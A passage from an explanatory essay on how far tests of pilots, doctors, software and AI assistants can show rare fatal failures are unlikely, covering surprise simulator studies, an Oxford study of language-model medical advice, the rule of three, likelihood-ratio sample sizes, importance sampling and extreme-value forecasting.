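No pilot completed more steps when surprised than when warned. Six completed the same number, and five completed three fewer. On average, pilots first moved the controls after 4.1 seconds when surprised and 2.0 seconds when warned, although some of that delay was the time it took to look up from the sickness scale.

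The cover story worked, as the pilots rated their surprise on a scale from 0 to 10 at an average of 8.4 in the unannounced stall and 1.4 in the announced one. One pilot said he'd had a different "mental image" of what was coming and "had to switch". This fits the explanation Landman and colleagues favour, which is that pilots interpret their instruments in the light of what they think is happening. A pilot with the wrong idea must replace it before he can use the right procedure.

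All 20 pilots recovered without a dramatic loss of height, even when surprised. The study is stronger evidence that surprise degrades a practised procedure than that it would have caused a crash. It may understate the problem, because the pilots were not significantly more anxious in the surprise stall, and people in a falling airliner probably would be. But many of the pilots missed steps even with a warning, so the practice had not made them proficient, and Landman and colleagues accept that full proficiency might protect a pilot from surprise.

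Twenty pilots are also too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. If 6 out of 20 push the nose down first, the true share among similar pilots could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. The drop is more trustworthy than either percentage because the same pilots were tested under both conditions.

### Practising for something else

If scripted practice leaves pilots unprepared for surprises, less predictable practice might help. A follow-up experiment in Delft tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, quite unlike the airliners they flew. All 20 practised for about half an hour on the same three problems: an engine failure during take-off, an engine failure during a low pass over the runway, and a rudder fault during a low pass.

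Ten pilots practised from a script. The instructor told them which failure was coming and how to deal with it, and they flew nearly identical runs one after another. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the problems and varied the wind, the timing of the failure and the side it happened on. Before each new problem, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

Everyone then flew a circuit from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, a pilot had to understand that a working engine on one side can roll the aircraft over at low speed, and so approach faster or use less power. Neither group had practised this landing.

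Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, but only two of the ten with scripted practice did. Four pilots in the scripted group lost control completely, and three in that group responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

During practice, pilots in the group that later did better generally took longer to identify the failure, because nobody had told them what it was. An examiner who compared the groups on those practice runs could easily have preferred the group that later did worse.

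The pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that slowly drifted away from the true speed. The groups did not differ significantly in how they handled it. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how engines, rudder and speed affect one another, without making them better at handling surprises in general. An examiner should be just as careful in interpreting a surprise test, because coping with an unannounced engine failure shows that a pilot can recognise engine failures but may show little about how he would handle instrument faults.

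With ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Two successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The test also came right after the practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted until the pilots' next check.

Examiners can't script every possible surprise. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, point out that advanced aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a procedure for each. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) concluded from accident and incident reports that almost anything can surprise a crew, so its *Startle Effect Management* argues against limiting surprise training to particular events. NLR taught 40 KLM pilots a general technique for collecting themselves after an unexpected event.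 In later simulator scenarios the pilots were better at gathering information, although NLR thought they would need more repetition for the technique to stay effective.

### Good medical knowledge, bad medical advice

Language models have a similar weakness. They can do well on written medical cases and still be of little help to a person who is ill, because no one has written up that person's symptoms as a case.

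Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone with a medical problem at home. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth, a control group, could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

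When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, while participants who used those same models did so in less than 34.5 percent. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent of cases, and the participants who used them did so in less than 44.2 percent. Those participants did no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants left out details that a doctor would have asked about. The models often mentioned a relevant condition among other suggestions, but participants didn't always pick the right one. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

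Before a release, a developer could use simulated participants, which are much cheaper than human ones. Bean and colleagues tried this by having a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the real participants did. A developer who relied on them would have noticed that conversation makes the task harder, but would have badly underestimated how much. Scores on standard medical exam questions did not predict the failures either.

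The experiment resembles Casner's in that whoever wrote the script had already done a difficult part of the job. The 747 pilots knew the right procedure once the situation made clear which emergency they had, and the models identified the right condition once a doctor had written down the relevant symptoms.

The Oxford figures may not hold for patients today, for two reasons. The participants were acting out a written scenario, so this was also a simulated test. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones have much more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem with the old ones. A newer model might do much better if it asks the right follow-up questions, but developers can only find out by repeating the experiment with real users.

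### The missing assumption

Written cases are a different mix from the cases real patients present, and Kaur showed that making no errors on one mix doesn't limit how many errors could occur on another. To set a limit, the tester has to assume something about how the two mixes are related.

Suppose that a medical assistant is right whenever the description of the patient is complete and wrong whenever an important detail is missing. With invented proportions, its error rates are:

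- In the test: 100% complete × 0% wrong + 0% incomplete × 100% wrong = **0% wrong**
- In real use: 40% complete × 0% wrong + 60% incomplete × 100% wrong = **60% wrong**

One way to link test results to real use is to assume that the assistant makes errors equally often on a given kind of case in both. A tester who has measured the error rate for every kind of case can then calculate the real error rate by weighting each rate by how common that kind is in real use. A weaker assumption is enough for an upper limit. Suppose the assistant treats identical cases the same way in the test and in real use, and no case is more than five times as common in real use as in the test. Then the real error rate is at most five times the error rate on the test mix. If the test supports a limit of 1 percent, the limit for real use is 5 percent.

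Both calculations fail if the test omits a kind of case. The tester has no error rate for the first calculation, and the second multiplies the case's frequency in the test, which is zero, so the result stays at zero however common the case really is. The ambulance service couldn't check whether the test included infants, mumbling medics and wrong pulse readings unless it already knew to look for them.

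In Kaur's comparison of safety tests with real user queries, the average similarity was about 0.18 within the test collections and about 0.06 between them and the real queries. On other measures, the two test collections differed from each other about as much as from the real queries. So a developer can't assume that adding the second collection brings a test closer to ordinary use.

Such figures are useful as a warning, but they measure how similar the texts are, while the assumption linking the test to real use is about errors. Two almost identical messages can get opposite answers, as happened to participants given the brain-bleed scenario. A test could also look quite unlike real use and still predict performance well, if the model makes the same mistakes in both.

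### Fairness, surprise and search

Surprising pilots in a simulator can take more than leaving the event unannounced. Landman and colleagues had to tell an elaborate lie to surprise pilots who had just practised stalls there. An examiner could hardly invent a new lie for every licence check, and pilots would warn their colleagues about last month's. It would be easier to keep the list of possible events long and the timing unpredictable. Candidates would still know that something was coming, as they do in any test they know they are taking, but they would have to work out what it was.

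Defenders of standard scripts reasonably reply that unpredictable tests are unfair. Two equally good pilots might each be able to handle 80 percent of the emergencies in a large collection. If the examiner draws five at random for each pilot and requires a perfect score, each has a 33 percent chance of passing, and there is a 44 percent chance that only one passes. A pilot who loses her licence this way could fairly complain that she got harder questions. With a standard script, everyone gets the same questions, examiners can agree beforehand on what counts as a correct response, and an airline can compare this year's results with last year's.

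But if pilots know the five emergencies in advance, a pilot who has learned only those five will also get a perfect score. The candidates are treated equally, but the test misses a difference between them that could kill passengers. Equal treatment matters a great deal when choosing between two applicants for one job, but when deciding whether someone can safely fly an airliner, it should matter less than whether the test can detect a pilot who can't.

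Examiners can keep some parts of a scenario fixed and vary others, so that candidates' results are still largely comparable but the event is harder to predict. In the Delft practice runs, the underlying problem stayed the same while the wind, the timing and the failed side changed. An examiner could do this in a test, after trying the variants on other pilots to check that they are about equally difficult. The test could also have a standard part for comparing candidates and an unpredictable part with its own pass mark. This would take more simulator time, and examiners would have to agree on how to mark responses that nobody planned for.

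The fairness objection is weaker for an AI system. A pilot may get a few hours in the simulator at each check, while a developer can run a model through ten thousand varied cases, so chance differences in difficulty have little effect on the overall result. Predictability is a bigger problem, because developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. Kaur recommends that independent bodies restrict access to some collections of test cases. A model can get through many written cases in a night, but testing with real people remains slow and expensive.

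Developers can also have software search for failures. In a driving simulator, the software might delay a pedestrian's first step by a tenth of a second, check whether the car comes closer to hitting her, and keep adjusting the timing until it hits her. For a triage assistant, it could remove one detail at a time from a casualty's description until the answer changes. Such a search can find combinations of conditions that no examiner would have thought to script.

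When software searches for scenarios that make a car crash, the share of crashes it finds isn't the car's failure rate, because the search favors scenarios likely to cause one. A car that crashes in 50 of 1,000 searched scenarios might crash in one of a million ordinary ones. The developer still has to judge whether the dangerous combinations of conditions could happen and how often.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Kaur shows that its significance depends on how well the search distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose the search would find a failure in 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If it would also find a failure in 85 percent of acceptable systems, perhaps because it counts trivial mistakes, finding nothing reduces the odds by only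 a third. A developer who advertises only the 90 percent figure leaves out the rate for acceptable systems, which readers need to tell these two searches apart.

Kaur also warns that an expert who tries a hundred attacks on a model, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial, because the attempts depend on one another. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different expert or a different random starting point.

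Testers can check how well the search works by running it on a system with a known defect. The ambulance service could ask for a version of the triage assistant that deliberately mishandles infants, and see how often the search catches the defect. If the simulator has no infants, the search will never catch it.

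## How many passes are needed when failures are rare and fatal

Suppose the ambulance service adds the missing infants and makes the tidy descriptions realistic, so that its 300 simulated casualties are a random sample of the ones its crews will meet. The assistant again makes no fatal error. The service still can't conclude that the assistant will never make one, because an assistant that kills one casualty in 1,000 will usually get through 300 without killing anybody.

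### The rule of three

Let p be the assistant's fatal-error rate. The chance that it gets through one case without a fatal error is 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that it gets through n cases is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases:

| True fatal-error rate | Chance of 300 clean cases |
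|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

If the probability of failure in each independent trial is p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the upper limit on p at the value that makes this probability 5 percent. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3 at the limit. After n independent trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

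For the triage assistant, 3/300 is 1 percent. A service that sorts 5,000 casualties a year could therefore lose 50 of them to the assistant's mistakes, and that would still be consistent with the test result. To rule out a fatal error rate of 1 in 10,000, the assistant would have to handle about 30,000 cases without a fatal error, or about 47,000 in total if it made one.

The 95 percent means that an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 percent or more will get a clean record at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that an assistant with a clean record has a rate below 1 percent may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely such a rate was before the test.

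The limit covers all kinds of fatal error combined. Examiners who track many kinds of mistake and see some of them need a higher limit if it must hold at once for every kind they didn't see. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from the limit ln(M/α)/n, where M is the number of kinds, α is the accepted risk of being wrong and n is the number of cases. With 20 kinds, 300 cases and a 5 percent risk, the limit is 2 percent. They also prove that the number of cases alone gives no useful limit if the number of possible kinds is unbounded.

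If a trainee medic treats 20 simulated casualties in an examination without making a fatal error, the exact calculation shows only that her fatal error rate is below 14 percent. Examiners who pass her rely mostly on other things they know about her.

### Thirty scripts with ten variants each

The rule of three assumes 300 independent cases, but examiners are more likely to write 30 scripts and make ten variants of each by changing the casualty's age, the weather or the wording. If the assistant knows that a rigid abdomen can mean internal bleeding, it will probably pass all ten variants of a script that tests this, and if it doesn't know, it may fail most of them. The examiners therefore learn less from the second variant than from the first.

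Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per script and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same script, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Dividing 300 cases by 1.9 gives an effective sample of about 158, which raises the rule-of-three limit from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. With a correlation of 1, the effective sample would be only 30 cases and the limit about 10 percent.

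Adding variants helps little. A hundred variants of each script would make 3,000 cases, but at the same correlation they would provide only as much evidence as 275 independent cases.

Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic, because the design effect describes how much an estimate varies, not how likely a record with no errors is. The more careful beta-binomial model lets the error rate differ from script to script. With an average error rate of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 cases count as about 210 independent ones under that model, and the 3,000 count as nearly 700. The heuristic therefore understates the evidence in this example, though both methods show that treating the variants as independent overstates it.

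The correlation is hard to estimate because an assistant that makes no fatal errors during the test provides no data on whether its fatal errors cluster. Examiners could estimate it from minor errors, which are more common, but only by assuming that fatal errors cluster in the same way.

Kaur gives an example from the 2023 model card for Claude 2, a language model made by Anthropic. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card reports only how many prompts produced such a response. On one of the four prompts, about half of the model's responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent, but not the rate per response, which matters more to people who use the model.

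### How far a clean record should change an opinion

The service can use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the assistant's failure rate, but that limit alone doesn't settle whether to approve the assistant. In the July 2026 preprint that sets out the three conditions for a clean result, Kaur also calculates how much a clean record should change an examiner's mind.

Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the assistant is unsafe, with a fatal-error rate u, or it is acceptable, with a lower rate s. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is the chance of getting one from the unsafe assistant divided by the chance of getting one from the acceptable assistant:

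likelihood ratio = [(1 − u) / (1 − s)]ⁿ

The service multiplies its earlier odds that the assistant is unsafe by this ratio to get its new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the assistant is acceptable.

Suppose "unsafe" means 1 fatal error in 100 cases and "acceptable" means half that rate. An unsafe assistant is then 0.22 times as likely as an acceptable one to pass 300 simulated cases without a fatal error. If the service initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, 300 clean cases should lower its estimate of the chance that the assistant is unsafe from 50 percent to 18 percent. If "unsafe" instead means 1 in 10,000 and "acceptable" means 1 in 20,000, the service learns almost nothing from the same result, because the ratio is 0.985 and the chance falls only from 50 percent to 49.6 percent.

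To find out how many clean cases it needs, the service first chooses a threshold, τ, the highest ratio it would accept as sufficient evidence. The formula for the likelihood ratio then gives:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − u) / (1 − s)]

For small rates, the number of cases needed is roughly −ln τ / (u − s), so testing for failures that are ten times rarer requires ten times as many cases.

Kaur derives the threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be how many times worse it is to approve an unsafe assistant than to delay an acceptable one, and let O₀ be the odds, before the test, that the assistant is unsafe. Approval is the better choice only if the odds after the test are at most 1/L. The threshold is therefore:

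τ = 1 / (L·O₀)

If a wrong approval is 100 times worse than a needless delay, and the odds start out even, the threshold is 0.01. The service then needs 915 clean cases if it is worried about a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is worried about 1 in 10,000.

The number of clean cases needed depends heavily on the starting odds. A sceptic who thinks the assistant is ten times more likely to be unsafe than acceptable would need about 138,000 clean cases for the 1-in-10,000 rate. An enthusiast who thinks it is a hundred times more likely to be acceptable than unsafe gets a threshold of 1 and would approve it without a test. A developer that sets its own starting odds could therefore use them to avoid testing. Kaur wants developers to publish L and O₀ with each result and to register their decision criteria in advance.

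Kaur's table of claims lists how many independent clean cases each kind of claim requires. The acceptable rate is again half the unsafe rate.

| Claim after a clean test | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of "unsafe" have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe system had less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
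| The odds of "unsafe" have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of "unsafe" have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Passing all of them could support every claim in the first column, only the weakest in the second, and none in the others. Developers can state an upper limit on the failure rate with any number of cases. For example, no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench would support a limit of about 1 in 174. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a rough ceiling on what a developer can run, which is too few to support any claim in the last column.

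The same formulas show when one fatal failure should count for more than a clean record. With 300 cases, the two carry equal weight, in opposite directions, if the unsafe rate is about 1 in 430. If the service is worried about a lower rate, the failure is the stronger evidence. At 1 in 10,000, a clean record lowers the odds of "unsafe" by 1.5 percent, while one failure nearly doubles them.

If an unsafe assistant makes a fatal error in 1 of every 100 cases, a clean record is stronger evidence than a record with one error. Such an assistant should make about three fatal errors in 300 cases, so even one is fewer than expected and lowers the odds that the assistant is unsafe to 0.44 of what they were. This only makes it more likely that the assistant kills one casualty in 200 rather than one in 100, and an ambulance service could reasonably reject it at either rate.

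The service should still look closely at that one error. If testers can reproduce it, they know the assistant can make it, which they could not have learned from any number of clean cases. They may also find that the assistant makes the same mistake with every infant.

Kaur's result is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates in the table are assumptions. The required number of cases also depends on the comparison. If "acceptable" meant a rate close to zero instead of half the unsafe rate, the service would need about half as many cases. The calculation is useful because a developer can do it before the test to see whether the planned number of cases could support the intended claim.

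### A million years of flying

Butler and Finelli reached similar conclusions about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered flight-control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the software fails on a share p of its inputs, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Such software handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 per flight, so it must fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion.

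At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure, which is not enough to estimate the rate reliably. Butler and Finelli noted that because such systems are expensive, testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing. On their assumptions, the program has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch a billion of them. By the same reasoning, after 300 casualties without a failure, the service has about an even chance that the next 300 will also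 be free of failures.

Test-driving a car runs into the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to go to support three claims, and how long that would take 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

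| Claim about deaths | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The estimated rate is accurate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first figure again comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. The last is much larger because it takes more evidence to tell two similar rates apart than to set an upper limit on one. Kaur found the same with language models. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1 percent. That is far more than the 299 clean prompts in Kaur's table.

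A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepted Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but asked why they assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But putting that many cars on public roads would be more like launching the product than testing it beforehand. Injuries are more common than deaths, so Kalra and Paddock found them much easier to test for. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and their 100 cars could cover that in two months.

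These calculations also assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. In practice, engineers repair the faults they find, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a worse fault. If the developer retrains the triage assistant after its first fatal error, the clean cases from before the retraining are evidence only about the old version.

Even when repairs work, each one tends to achieve less than the last, because testers usually find the faults that cause failures most often first. In tests of a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

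### When the tests are cheap

Systems that make few decisions take less time to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten hours would take about 16 months. They set this case aside because flight software can't process inputs that slowly. But a triage assistant only has to answer when a medic describes a casualty, so a developer could run 30,000 simulated cases quickly.

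Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right. A doctor who spends five minutes on each of 30,000 cases will need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A second program could mark the answers in minutes, but the service would then need evidence that this program almost never overlooks a fatal error.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They wrote that this makes other doubts more important, such as whether engineers can trust the equipment that runs the test and the program that judges the results. They also complained that other writers credited them with setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. They had set no such limit, because what testers can demonstrate depends on the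 system and on how much evidence they can gather.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

If most casualties are easy to sort, most random test cases are wasted. Suppose that one casualty in 1,000 is bleeding internally but still has a normal pulse, and that the assistant makes fatal errors only with such casualties. Its overall fatal-error rate is then below 1 in 10,000 if it makes fatal errors in fewer than one in ten of these difficult cases. By the rule of three, the service can show this by testing the assistant on 30 of them without a fatal error, instead of on 30,000 random cases.

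If the assistant makes some errors, the examiners can correct for having chosen difficult cases by reweighting the results to match the real mix of casualties. Suppose they test 500 difficult and 500 ordinary casualties, and the assistant gets five wrong, all of them difficult. The raw error rate is 0.5 percent. But the assistant fails on 1 percent of difficult casualties, which make up only a thousandth of real casualties, so the reweighted estimate is 1 in 100,000.

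The method is called importance sampling, and researchers have applied it to language model outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model towards harmful answers so that they appear more often in a sample, then using importance sampling to estimate how often the unsteered model would produce them. This takes far fewer samples than asking the model the same question repeatedly. It estimates the risk from a given question, so a developer who wants the overall risk must still find out which questions people will ask.

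In the triage example, the reduction from 30,000 cases to 30 depends on three assumptions. If the difficult casualties are really one in 100, the same 30 clean cases support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. If the assistant also makes fatal errors with ordinary casualties, the service needs more cases to test those separately. The simulated bleeding must also resemble real bleeding in every way that affects the assistant's answer.

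More simulated cases won't help with the last of these. Suppose the service is 95 percent sure that the simulated bleeding is realistic, and fears that the assistant will miss every real case if it isn't. However many simulations the assistant passes, the remaining 5 percent doubt adds an expected fatal-error rate of 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. That is half the 1 in 10,000 the service was willing to accept.

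Random tests have this weakness too, but it matters more here because nearly all the evidence comes from the rare cases. Real measurements of those cases are likely to be as scarce as they were for stalled airliners.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

A test without failures can still contain near-failures, such as a car that stops ten centimetres from a pedestrian. Hydrologists use similar evidence when they estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from a century of smaller ones. Their method, extreme value theory, describes how the largest values in a sample tend to grow as the sample gets bigger.

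Jones and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test question, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond with a particular unwanted behaviour, which may be far too small for the behaviour to appear in an ordinary test. They then use the highest probabilities in the test to forecast the highest that will occur when the model receives many more questions.

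In a simplified example with invented numbers, the riskiest of 1,000 questions has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in a million chance. If the risk keeps growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 100 million will have a 1 in 100 chance. The developer would have good reason to worry, even though the model has never given a dangerous answer.

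The forecast is only useful if the pattern continues and the test questions resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues hope that past questions will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest drawing test questions from earlier use or a small trial release. They also propose updating the forecast while the model is in use, so that developers notice if people start asking riskier questions. Their published method didn't adaptively check how well the extreme-value curve fitted each forecast or give a margin of uncertainty. They list both as possible improvements.

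Near-failures may also give no warning of some fatal errors. A car that brakes slightly too late will probably have some close calls before it hits anybody. But a triage assistant that misreads infants' breathing rates could assess every adult correctly by a wide margin and then be badly wrong about the first baby. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about digital systems in general, which tend to fail because of an unexpected combination of events rather than too much of some measurable stress.

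Butler and Finelli also warn against extrapolating from how often two programs fail separately to how often they fail together. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 100 million hours. Running them side by side for a year without a joint failure wouldn't establish that independence. If joint failures really happened once in 100,000 hours, the test would still have about a 92 percent chance of showing none.

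In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. An ambulance service that has a second AI model check the first should also expect the two to fail together more often than chance would predict, particularly if both learned from the same medical texts.

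### Evidence from before the test

The service also needs fewer cases if it starts with good evidence that the assistant is safe, which lowers the starting odds, O₀, in Kaur's formula. A strong enough prior belief can make up for almost any shortage of tests, but such a belief is hard to justify.

Littlewood and Strigini describe an engineer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000. The engineer essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing, because 1,000 hours without a failure add so little support for it.

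A developer's record usually provides only a little support for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who initially knows nothing about a development method, then sees it succeed n times out of n, should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful products, that is 6/7, which leaves a 14 percent chance that the sixth will fall short. This also assumes that the sixth product is the same kind of product as the first five. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and a triage assistant built on a new language model may have little in common with its predecessor even if it keeps the same name.

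Adding a long clean test to a good record should make an engineer more confident than either would alone, but not dramatically so. Engineers who build physical structures can often draw more confidence from a test, because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will normally hold 50. An AI assistant that correctly sorts a casualty with six injuries may still wrongly sort a casualty with one.

Standards for safety-critical software have dealt with this shortage of evidence differently. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Aviation's software standard set no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters didn't trust the available methods for estimating them, and gave guidance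 on good engineering practice instead. Under Britain's nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A reactor that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety system.

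## People who know they are being tested

The pilots who missed steps when a stall surprised them still knew they were in a simulator with researchers watching. On an ordinary working day nobody is watching, and people don't always work as well as they can.

Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance, which is what they do on an ordinary day. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied this distinction to jobs in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (1988) and listed three conditions that bring out maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to keep concentrating. A pilot's check in a simulator meets all three. Ordinary work can meet some of them, so the difference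 is a matter of degree.

### Cashiers in a hurry

Sackett and his colleagues studied supermarket cashiers because the checkout equipment already recorded how quickly each one worked, so they could measure typical performance without an observer. To measure maximum performance, they asked the cashiers to ring up a standard load of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could.

Cashiers' speed in the test correlated only weakly with their speed on the job, at about 0.14 among new hires and 0.32 among experienced cashiers. Hiring the fastest cashiers in the test would have made the checkout only slightly faster than hiring at random.

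Other jobs show a closer match between performance on a test and performance on ordinary days. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, combined the available studies and estimated a correlation of 0.42. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of the people in the top half on the test will also be in the top half on ordinary days, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task, the way researchers measured performance and the setting of the study, so it may not hold for medics or pilots.

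Beus and Whitman also found that ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance. This makes sense if nearly everyone tries hard in a test, because the remaining differences in performance would then mostly reflect skill. On an ordinary day, they also reflect how careful each person is. Suppose one medic wrongly sorts 1 casualty in 100 in a test and 6 in 100 at work, while another wrongly sorts 3 in 100 in a test and 4 in 100 at work. An examiner would prefer the first medic, even though patients would be better off with the second because he makes fewer mistakes at work.

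People may not perform in a real emergency as they do on an ordinary day, however. A pilot whose engine has just caught fire has plenty of motivation. Many fatal mistakes happen while the person making them still thinks nothing is wrong, so the gap between maximum and typical performance probably matters more for the dull work before an emergency, such as reading a checklist properly or looking again at a patient who seemed fine an hour ago.

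### Unannounced patients

*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Jan-Joost Rethans and colleagues, *BMJ*, 1991) compared how 36 Dutch general practitioners performed in an examination and in ordinary practice. In the examination, the doctors saw standardized patients, who are actors playing patients. Actors with the same complaints also visited the doctors' own surgeries during normal hours. The doctors had agreed to take part, but they didn't know which patients at their surgeries were actors. The researchers scored both sets of consultations against agreed standards for what a doctor should do.

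The doctors did more of what the standards required in the examination than in their surgeries. The doctors with the best examination scores were not generally the ones who did best in practice. The two sets of scores agreed better when the researchers accounted for how long the consultations lasted and how efficiently the doctors used the time.

Rethans and colleagues concluded that poor performance in practice doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor lacks competence. A doctor with a full waiting room may leave out a question that she would certainly ask in an examination. Sometimes that is negligent, but she may have good reason, because unlike an examination candidate, she can ask the patient to come back in a few days if the headache hasn't gone. On a checklist that gives a point for every question, she loses the point in either case.

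The result is also imprecise, because with 36 doctors an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.33. All of the doctors were qualified. If the researchers had included people who had never studied medicine, the examination would have predicted very well who would do badly in a surgery. An examination can therefore keep out people who don't know what to do even if it ranks qualified doctors poorly.

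Because people tend to try harder when they know they are being tested, a fail is more informative than a pass, at least as far as effort is concerned. Someone who can't sort casualties correctly while trying her hardest is unlikely to do better when she's tired and unobserved, unless nerves hurt her performance on the test. Someone who passes has shown that she can sort them correctly, but not that she will do so when she's tired and unobserved.

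### Six mice and a button

Some decisions are hard because every option hurts somebody. A medic with one stretcher and two badly injured people has to leave one behind. Examiners could ask candidates what they would do in such a case. Psychologists have asked this sort of question for decades with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

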